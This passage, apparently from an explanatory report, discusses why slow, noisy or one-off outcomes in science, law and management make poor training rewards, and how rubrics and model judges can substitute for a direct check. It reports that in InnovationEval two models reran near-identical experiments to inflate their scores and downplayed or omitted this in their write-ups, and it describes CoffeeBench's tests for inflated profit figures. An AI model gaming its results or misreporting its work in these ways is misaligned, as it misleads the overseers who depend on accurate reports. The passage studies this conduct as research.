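The simulation figure comes from Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and its partners. Its 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations took about six billion processor-hours. The assay range is SemiAnalysis's figure for a single biological experiment. For trials, Moore, Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on for approval, cost $19 million. Field studies vary too much for a typical price, but some have a minimum length, such as a trial of a new wheat variety, which can't finish before the wheat has grown.

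The cheaper checks also test narrower questions. A simulation shows what a molecule would do if the program's simplified physics were right. An assay shows what a compound does to bacteria in a dish, where there is no liver to break it down. A developer who replaces a trial with an assay, or an assay with a simulation, gets many more rewards for the same money but changes the task being rewarded.

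### Learning from experiments already done

One way to avoid running a slow experiment is to test the model on one that has already been done. The model predicts the result, and a program compares the prediction with what the laboratory found.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 measured structures. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in which organisers give out protein sequences and entrants predict the shapes. Laboratories have worked out these shapes but not yet published them, so AlphaFold couldn't have seen the answers. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers informally regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

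AlphaFold learned by imitating measured structures, but past results can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, used reinforcement learning in 2025 to train its chemistry model ether0 on about 640,000 questions built from experimental data.

Few fields have an archive as good as the Protein Data Bank. SemiAnalysis notes that scientific papers often disagree even on basic questions, so reference answers taken from them may contradict each other. Chemists also publish successful reactions far more often than failed ones. If a reaction works in one laboratory in five and only the successes are published, a model trained on the published record would learn that the reaction works. An archive also can't be used to score a molecule that nobody has made.

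### A predictor in place of the assay

For a new molecule, a developer can train a second model on past assays and use its prediction instead of a measurement. Stokes, Yang and colleagues did this to search for antibiotics in a 2020 paper. They first tested 2,335 compounds on *E. coli*, and 120 (5%) stopped it from growing. They trained a predictor on these results and used it to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. In laboratory tests, 51 of 99 highly ranked compounds stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with two of the 63 ranked lowest. At the original rate of 5%, finding 51 would have taken about 1,000 assays, though the comparison is approximate because the two collections of compounds differed. One of the 51, halicin, also worked against infections in mice.

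The researchers used the predictor to choose from a fixed list. A model trained with RL would instead invent new molecules to raise its score, which risks reward hacking.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues looked for this effect in 2019. They split a set of laboratory results in half, trained one predictor on each half, and had a program design molecules that scored well with the first. The first predictor's scores kept rising while the second's lagged behind, even though both were supposed to predict the same property. In 2022, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto argued that the two predictors had already disagreed about ordinary molecules, so the gap reflected poor predictors more than a program exploiting one of them. If they are right, better data will help a good deal, but the developer will still need to have some of the designs tested in a laboratory to find out whether the predictor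 is good enough.

### Laboratories that return results as rewards

Several companies are trying to run real experiments fast enough to train AI models on the results. Periodic Labs wants to build an AI scientist that learns from its own laboratory. As SemiAnalysis describes the plan, the model tests an idea in a rough simulation, then in more accurate ones, and only then in a physical experiment, whose result becomes the reward. Because it runs its own experiments, the company also knows exactly what went into each one, which published papers don't always include. Lila Sciences is building automated laboratories along similar lines. Medra, a robotics company, plans to sell experimental data to AI developers and leave the drug design to others.

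OpenAI has tried a small version of such a loop. GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory protocol, received the results and proposed further changes without human direction. OpenAI had to set up basic robots to do the experiments.

A 2023 study of an automated laboratory shows both its speed and a serious weakness. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tries to make inorganic materials that computers predict should be stable. A robot mixes powders, heats them in a furnace and takes an X-ray measurement of the product. Software then identifies the product from the X-ray pattern. If it isn't the target, another program picks a new recipe. In 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes for 58 target materials, and the researchers reported that it had made 41 of them.

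Leeman, Liu and colleagues went through the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They found the automated analysis unreliable. The predicted structures also gave each element its own place in the crystal, but elements often share places, and many of the products were probably known materials in which they do. The robots had done real experiments, but software interpreted the results. A model rewarded by that software could learn to make materials that the software misidentifies.

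Speed is also a problem. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day. At that rate, the 5.3 million attempts that R1-Zero made in training would take almost 700 years. More robots would help, but James Zou of Stanford University, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle some kinds of chemistry. He adds that animal experiments are much harder to automate. SemiAnalysis concludes that training on physical experiments will require algorithms that learn more from each one.

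### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib shows how long the check in the last row of the table can take. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein, TNIK, and design a molecule to block it. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced Phase 3, the final stage of testing, in July. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient had received a dose, in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

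A phase III trial of Rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, will recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow each for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they are getting. The main measure is how fast forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, declines over the year.

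The trial has to be this large because the measure is noisy. In an earlier trial (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. But the earlier trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the groups were so small that the margins of error overlapped.

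Suppose that changes in lung capacity vary between patients with a standard deviation of 200 millilitres. The difference between two groups of n patients then has a standard error of

200 × √(2/n)

With 18 patients per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 67 millilitres, and a useless drug would beat the placebo by at least 100 millilitres in about one trial in 15. With 160 per group, the standard error falls to about 22 millilitres, and a useless drug would almost never beat the placebo by that much.

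Even this trial uses lung capacity as a stand-in for what patients want, which is to live longer and breathe more easily. Lung capacity is only a good indication of both. The trial also records how long each patient's disease takes to get worse. A trial that waited for enough deaths to compare survival would have to be larger or longer.

The trial can't finish until a year after the last of the 320 patients joins. Such a trial would be impractical as a training reward. To compare eight molecules as RLVR compares eight attempts, a developer would need 2,560 patients. At the median price above, the trials would cost about $150 million and take years for a single step of training. If a drug failed, the developer wouldn't know whether to blame the choice of protein, the molecule or the dose.

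AI can speed up the work before a drug trial, and might also make the drugs more likely to succeed in trials. Approval of rentosertib would show that one drug found with AI works, but comparing success rates would require following many drugs, found with and without AI, through trials.

### More hypotheses than experiments

If AI speeds up ideas and analysis but not experiments, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

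The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter (an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours).

Codreanu and colleagues work mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, and they recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists' answers are recollections rather than measurements. A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a loss to science, since AI makes it easier to produce weak ones. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which is more worrying if it means they are avoiding ideas that are hard to test.

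Scientists' use of AI doesn't follow the order of the table. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. No program can reliably decide whether a summary of a paper is fair or a paragraph is clear, but a scientist who knows the subject can often judge both quickly. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. For everyday help, a quick check by the user may matter more than an automatic one.

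### Machine learning research as a mixed case

Research on AI itself is hard to place in the table. A program can read a model's training loss, its error in predicting text, at any moment, and even a slight improvement shows up in it. But someone has to train a model to get that number. OpenRSI, which turns well-known AI development work into tasks with fixed verifiers, lists three sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a widely used AI chip. At an illustrative $2 an hour, one run costs about $12,000 to $42,000, more than most laboratory assays cost.

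Researchers can use the loss only to settle a question that someone has already chosen. They still have to judge for themselves which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can develop a useful method for an open problem. The models had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, the researchers used self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

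*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after a similar amount of training time, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol would have reached 35%, but its method made training much slower. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from techniques it had already learned.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. If identical runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will, on average, score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A person therefore still has to check how the model got its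 score, even though the score itself is easy to read.

Newer models probably had SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best result of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so having the right idea wasn't enough. InnovationEval has only tested one invention so far. Owen and Bye expect models to improve, because recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

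Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and removed the score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU time and open web access to write a paper on each question. The human researchers then reviewed its papers as they would conference submissions.

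They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The model had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU environments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors. Its judgment was much worse than its engineering. It dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both attempts left more than half of the model budget unspent.

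Verifier's law predicts this split between good engineering and poor judgment, because an agent can test whether code runs, but nothing in the task shows whether an idea deserves another week. Still, two papers can't rule out other explanations. A differently organised agent might have done better, although Kirgis and colleagues saw almost all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches.

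One result suggests a check for research papers might be possible. The model could request reviews from a separate copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that human experts later criticised. The model mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer that could reliably judge research might drive quick progress through RL. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether this one can tell good research from bad would require giving it good papers as well.

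Human reviewers would provide a noisy reward. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Plesner and colleagues found that training can tolerate a fair amount of random error. However, training is impractical if experts need days to check every attempt.

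AI can speed up research without doing whole projects. From August to October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

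Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Scores on those tasks would rise faster whether AI were speeding up all of Anthropic's research or only the parts that are easy to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

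Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes to track the whole job instead. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions with hardware and software. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One group covers monitoring a training run, catching problems and fixing them.

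Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4, it does most of the task while a person supervises. Epoch AI lists parts of a task separately if they might be automated at very different times. It also separates out decisions that depend on taste, such as whether to scale up a new training recipe, because researchers disagree about how soon AI will make them well.

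The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it admits are quite subjective, and they measure how much AI does, not how easily the work can be checked. A second rating for ease of checking could show whether AI takes over the tasks that are easiest to check first. Even a complete list of tasks could miss some of the change, because it describes how people do research. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, for example, and they may make progress in ways that aren't on the list.

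## Law, management and strategy: late, noisy and one-off outcomes

A clinical trial takes years, but it compares the drug with a placebo and enrols enough patients for luck to average out. Lawyers and managers rarely have either advantage. A client has one lawsuit and a company follows one strategy, so nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

Patel's point that a developer can't rerun a court case also applies to building a business. Such work is hard to check because its outcomes can be late, noisy or one-off, though not always all three.

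### Delay, noise and the missing alternative

Delay is the time between a decision and the result that shows whether it was right. A lawyer who drafts a clause limiting a supplier's liability finds out how well it works only if something goes wrong and the customer sues, perhaps ten years later. A manager who opens a factory may wait just as long to learn whether there is enough demand for its products.

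Noise is variation in the result that is unrelated to the quality of the work. A good argument can lose because a witness makes a poor impression. A shop manager who orders far too many umbrellas can seem to have judged demand well if the month is wet.

The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A client who accepts $80,000 to settle a claim never learns what the court would have awarded, and a company that hires one of two finalists never learns how well the other would have done the job.

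Having a model predict the results of lawsuits that ended years ago avoids the delay, as old records do in science, and using more cases reduces noise. But neither shows what would have happened under a different decision, because the records contain only what people actually did. Experiments can sometimes estimate this. An online shop can show two prices to randomly chosen visitors and compare the sales, but it can't run such a test on a decision to merge with a competitor.

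RLVR relies on this kind of comparison, so a model trained with GRPO can't learn from a single attempt at a task. A model trained with the older method can, but that method uses a second model that must first learn from the results of many similar cases.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a new AI adviser wins more often than its present one. The true win rates are 55% and 50%. The firm accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of comparable cases it needs for each adviser is

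n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many cases.

| Win rates | Cases needed for each adviser |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | About 90 |
| 60% and 50% | About 380 |
| 55% and 50% | About 1,560 |
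| 51% and 50% | About 39,200 |

If each adviser took 20 comparable cases to judgment every year, telling 55% from 50% would take 78 years.

A training run doesn't have to meet this standard before each update, because random errors largely cancel over many attempts. But in litigation, making many attempts means handling many real clients' lawsuits.

### Which disputes reach a court

Even 1,560 is optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the cases that reach judgment are typical. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that they aren't, since some disputes are much more likely to settle than others.

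In the model that Klerman and Lee (2025) review in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a dispute goes to trial when the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement suits both. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more in total than settling. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's estimate. In a close case, a moderate disagreement about the facts could lead the plaintiff to estimate 50% and the defendant 16%, so they go to trial. In a case the plaintiff will almost certainly lose, the same disagreement produces estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

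The win rate at trial is a misleading measure of a lawyer's work because it leaves out settlements. Suppose two lawyers each have 100 clients with strong claims and 20 with close ones. One settles all the strong claims on good terms and wins 10 of the 20 close cases at trial, a win rate of 50%. The other is a worse negotiator and fails to settle 20 of the strong claims. At trial, this lawyer wins 18 of those and 10 of the close cases, which is 28 out of 40, or 70%.

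Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at around two-thirds. At that rate, it would take at least 4,680 disputes to produce 1,560 that don't settle, and courts dismiss some of those without a trial.

Selection can also work in opposite directions. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed medical malpractice files and found that 10% of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one, so strong claims tended to settle. In thirteenth-century English prosecutions, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties had fought and 37% in cases they had tried to settle. A study of New York cases found almost no selection. A developer therefore couldn't use the same correction for every kind of dispute.

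Priest and Klein also predicted that, when both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs would tend to win about half of trials whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this. The best evidence comes from Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995), where win rates were very close to 50% when few cases went to trial but varied widely otherwise. Klerman and Lee think researchers can still learn something from verdicts, so court records have some use for training, but a raw win rate would be a poor reward.

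Opponents also adapt. If an AI adviser raises its clients' win rate to 55%, opposing lawyers can start using it too, and the rate may fall back to 50% even though the advice is just as good. Earlier cases are then a poor guide to later ones. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that almost every white-collar profession involves dealing with other people, whose behaviour is almost impossible to simulate.

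### Checks for individual tasks

Lawyers don't spend all their time winning cases, and some of their work is easy to check.

| Legal task | Check available today | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking citations | A program looks up each case and compares the quotation | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Finding a clause | A program compares the answer with contracts that lawyers have already labelled | Clauses the lawyers overlooked, and wording whose effect is unclear |
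| Drafting | A program finds undefined terms and broken cross-references, and a lawyer judges the rest | Whether the document will hold up in a dispute |
| Advising on settlement | None, though the parties know the amount they agreed | What a trial would have brought |
| Arguing | The court's decision, often months or years later | Whether another argument would have done better |

A program can catch a citation to an invented case in seconds, so citation checking is a good candidate for RLVR. Rewarding the choice of which real case to rely on is much harder.

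Management divides in a similar way.

| Management task | Check available today | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | A program confirms that every shift has enough staff and nobody exceeds the permitted hours | Whether the forecast of demand was right |
| Budgeting | A program adds up the totals, and the accounts later show what each department spent | Whether the money would have done more good elsewhere |
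| Hiring | Performance reviews and resignations, months later | How the rejected applicants would have done |
| Choosing a strategy | Profit, years later | What another strategy would have earned, and how much was luck |

Comparing a budget with actual spending can be a weaker check than it looks. A department with a budget of $1 million tends to spend $1 million, so the accounts can match the plan exactly even if the amount was wrong.

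### Experiments on legal work

Researchers have mostly tested AI on legal work by grading documents, which avoids all three obstacles. In the first randomised trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), some law students could use GPT-4, and the graders didn't know which students had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

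In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools by randomly assigning students to work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (which bases its answers on legal sources it has looked up) or without AI. The study had 127 students, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. Both tools improved the quality of the work as well, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The tools did especially well at drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit).

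Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran another trial with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group used AI from the start, and the other used it only to edit the final memo (Midwest Frontier AI). Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026) reports that the first group's summaries of the law were 50% to 70% better. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports an overall improvement of nearly 60%.

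When all the students then used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved but some strong ones got worse. A programmer whose revision breaks something can see a test fail and go back to the earlier version, but the students had no similar way to see that a revision had made a memo worse.

No client or court used this work to decide anything. The trials are therefore good evidence that AI helps students produce better documents, but they provide no evidence that it gets clients better settlements or judgments. The students also used models that are now well out of date, so the size of the improvement may differ today.

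### Running a simulated business

Management experiments more often grade an outcome, but usually an artificial one. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that real markets have hidden conditions and no single right course of action, while simpler markets are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business difficult.

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. It pays for research and advertising immediately, but the benefits may take weeks to arrive. It also has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

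GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although all three used the same random seed. Someone who saw only one of these runs could have judged the model very good or very bad, depending on the run. Claude Fable 5 had the best single result, $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in one of its three runs.

A fixed set of rules without a language model made $15.8 million, more than any model's best run. But Chen and colleagues chose those rules by trying many combinations and keeping the best, while each model had only three runs. A real company can't practise repeatedly like this.

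Chen and colleagues also found that removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when they shortened the simulation to 50 days, all the models finished with less cash than they started with. That suggests a long horizon isn't their only problem, though a shorter run also leaves investments less time to pay off.

A longer simulation can help separate skill from luck. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts models in charge of the finances of a simulated lender for 132 months, long enough for several booms and recessions. A model that borrowed heavily might look excellent if the test ended during the first boom.

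A simulator can also show what would have happened if a company had been run differently. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight companies, each run by a different model, into one market for 500 days. They then reran the market with one model replaced by a fixed set of rules and let the other seven respond. They did this for every model under three sets of random conditions.

GPT-6 Astra did best, finishing $117,000 above its company's starting value on average. Five of the eight models did worse than the fixed rules, and 145 of the 216 company results were losses.

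The reruns also showed how each model affected its rivals, which its own profit doesn't measure. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more than the rules did in its place, but its seven rivals together did $221,000 worse. Astra earned $116,000 more than the rules, and its rivals did $350,000 better. A developer who rewarded only a company's own profit would slightly prefer Sol, even though much of its gain may have come from taking rivals' customers. Even with reruns, Yan and colleagues found relatively stable effects in only four of the 56 pairings of a model with a rival.

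Profit figures also have to be accurate to serve as a check. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and KPMG, a model runs a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days and is scored on net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. *CoffeeBench* also tests whether models under pressure inflate their figures, because performance targets are a common cause of accounting fraud in human companies. Training that rewarded a model for the profit it reported could teach it to inflate that profit.

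### Running a real shop and café

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has put models in charge of real businesses. A lead agent delegates purchasing and customer messages to other agents and hires people for the physical work, according to Fortune (2026).

In April 2026 it opened a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna interviewed and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). In August Luna, which had forgotten the policy it had written, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). By September the shop was losing money, though its employees were satisfied (Schäfer, 2026, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*).

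The company's Stockholm café, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona, has done no better. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café made $5,700 in sales in about its first month and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped setup costs explained the loss. But Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

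These are real outcomes, but nobody has run the same café with a human manager. New cafés often struggle, so the losses alone don't show how much Mona is to blame. Still, some of its decisions were clearly bad. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory.

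### How people learn from the same feedback

People become good lawyers and managers even though their results are just as late and noisy. They learn mainly from sources other than verdicts and annual profits, such as correction by senior colleagues. When a junior lawyer drafts a letter, a senior colleague might cross out a paragraph and explain why. The junior finds out the same day which paragraph was wrong, which losing the case three years later wouldn't reveal.

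A judge who rejects an argument also usually explains what was wrong with it, which is far more informative than a score of 0. Both people and models learn from published judgments. However, much of the reasoning behind business decisions is discussed only in private meetings.

Other signals arrive during the work. A lawyer can tell from a judge's questions that an argument isn't convincing, and a café manager can see at closing time that half the bread is left. These signals are only proxies for what the client or owner wants. A café that never has bread left over may be turning customers away.

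A developer could train a model on this feedback, by collecting senior lawyers' corrections or rewarding a café agent for wasting less bread. But current training methods need far more corrections than a person does, and each one takes an expert's time.

People may also learn less from experience than their reputations suggest. If 1,000 managers each had a 50% chance of a good year regardless of skill, about 31 would have five good years in a row, and their companies might well promote them for it.

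Automation could make apprenticeships scarcer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people build expertise by doing routine work, so companies that give this work to AI will later lack experts who can check what AI produces. They also predict that experts will turn their own judgment into training data for the systems that replace them. Both predictions come from an economic model, and the Minnesota trial offers a little evidence against the first. According to Minnesota Law, students who had used AI to summarise the law later wrote better analyses without it. But the trial covered only a few tasks, while a lawyer's apprenticeship takes years.

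## Rubrics and model judges as substitutes for a check

AI developers turn expert judgment into a training reward by having an expert write a rubric, a list of criteria for a task. A language model then acts as the judge and marks each attempt against the rubric. For example, a senior lawyer could write down once what a good memo must contain, and the model would mark every draft against that list. The model can apply one rubric to millions of attempts at a task, which is more than experts can review.

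The best-known rubrics belong to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. Physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Researchers now use HealthBench to train models as well as to test them.

### From criteria to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. A man weighing 65 kilograms has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

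The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the 780 units from the patient's data and recommends giving all of them. Answer B says only "Give about 150 units over four hours."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Not met | Not met |
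| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that the case is severe and needs caution | 2 | Not met | Not met |

The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Answer A gets 8/22, or 0.36, and Answer B gets 5/22, or 0.23. The original rubric also deducts a point for ignoring the danger of rapid correction. Both answers ignore that danger. Answer A recommends five times the right dose but scores higher, so training would favour it over Answer B. A developer could prevent this by making the correct dose a mandatory criterion, as FrontierCode does for the essentials of a code change.

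Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it's harder to see why an answer got its score.

### Who writes the rubric

In their main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on about 20,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. Using the same general criteria, such as concision, for every question worked less well than using separate rubrics, because the general criteria missed what each question required.

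A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, and compared different sources of the reward.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

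A model can therefore write rubrics about as useful as a physician's, but only if it has a good answer to work from. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that model-written rubrics have so far fallen short of experts' rubrics, but in those comparisons the model had no reference solution. An expert or a stronger model still has to supply a rubric or a good answer for each task.

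Another source is a record of which of two answers people preferred. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model write rubrics in bulk and emphasises consistency with such preferences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train the rubric writer too. In their system, Rubric-ARM, one model writes a rubric, a second uses it to choose between two answers, and both get a reward if the choice matches the recorded preference. The researchers train the two models in turn because training both at once is unstable. Rubric-ARM beat earlier judges by 4.7% on average on tests of how well a judge predicts preferences. But it can learn only what the recorded preferences reflect, so it won't learn to value a legal argument that the annotators failed to appreciate.

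### Comparing attempts and scoring steps

A judge can also compare attempts with each other, which is often easier than scoring each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) did this for short stories. A fixed copy of the original model compared every pair of stories on one criterion, such as plot, and each story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per task.

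The researchers added a criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half of the total weight. They chose this pace after training models on a single criterion. The models kept getting better on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then fell.

With the full method, the trained model's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, according to GPT-5.2. The win rate fell to 55.7% when the judge gave each story a score instead of comparing pairs. On HealthBench, comparing pairs made little difference. Motwani and colleagues think this is because medical criteria are more factual. A judge can tell fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but not how good a plot is on an absolute scale.

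Their HealthBench result also gives some reason to doubt that each question needs its own rubric. Training on 13 general criteria, added gradually, improved the model by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training on a separate rubric for each question. However, the researchers had drawn those 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they already knew what the test rewarded.

Rubrics can also score intermediate steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right. For long research tasks, Motwani and colleagues propose, but haven't yet tested, training a model first on finding sources, then on combining them, and finally on writing the report, with new criteria at each stage.

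### When people do the grading

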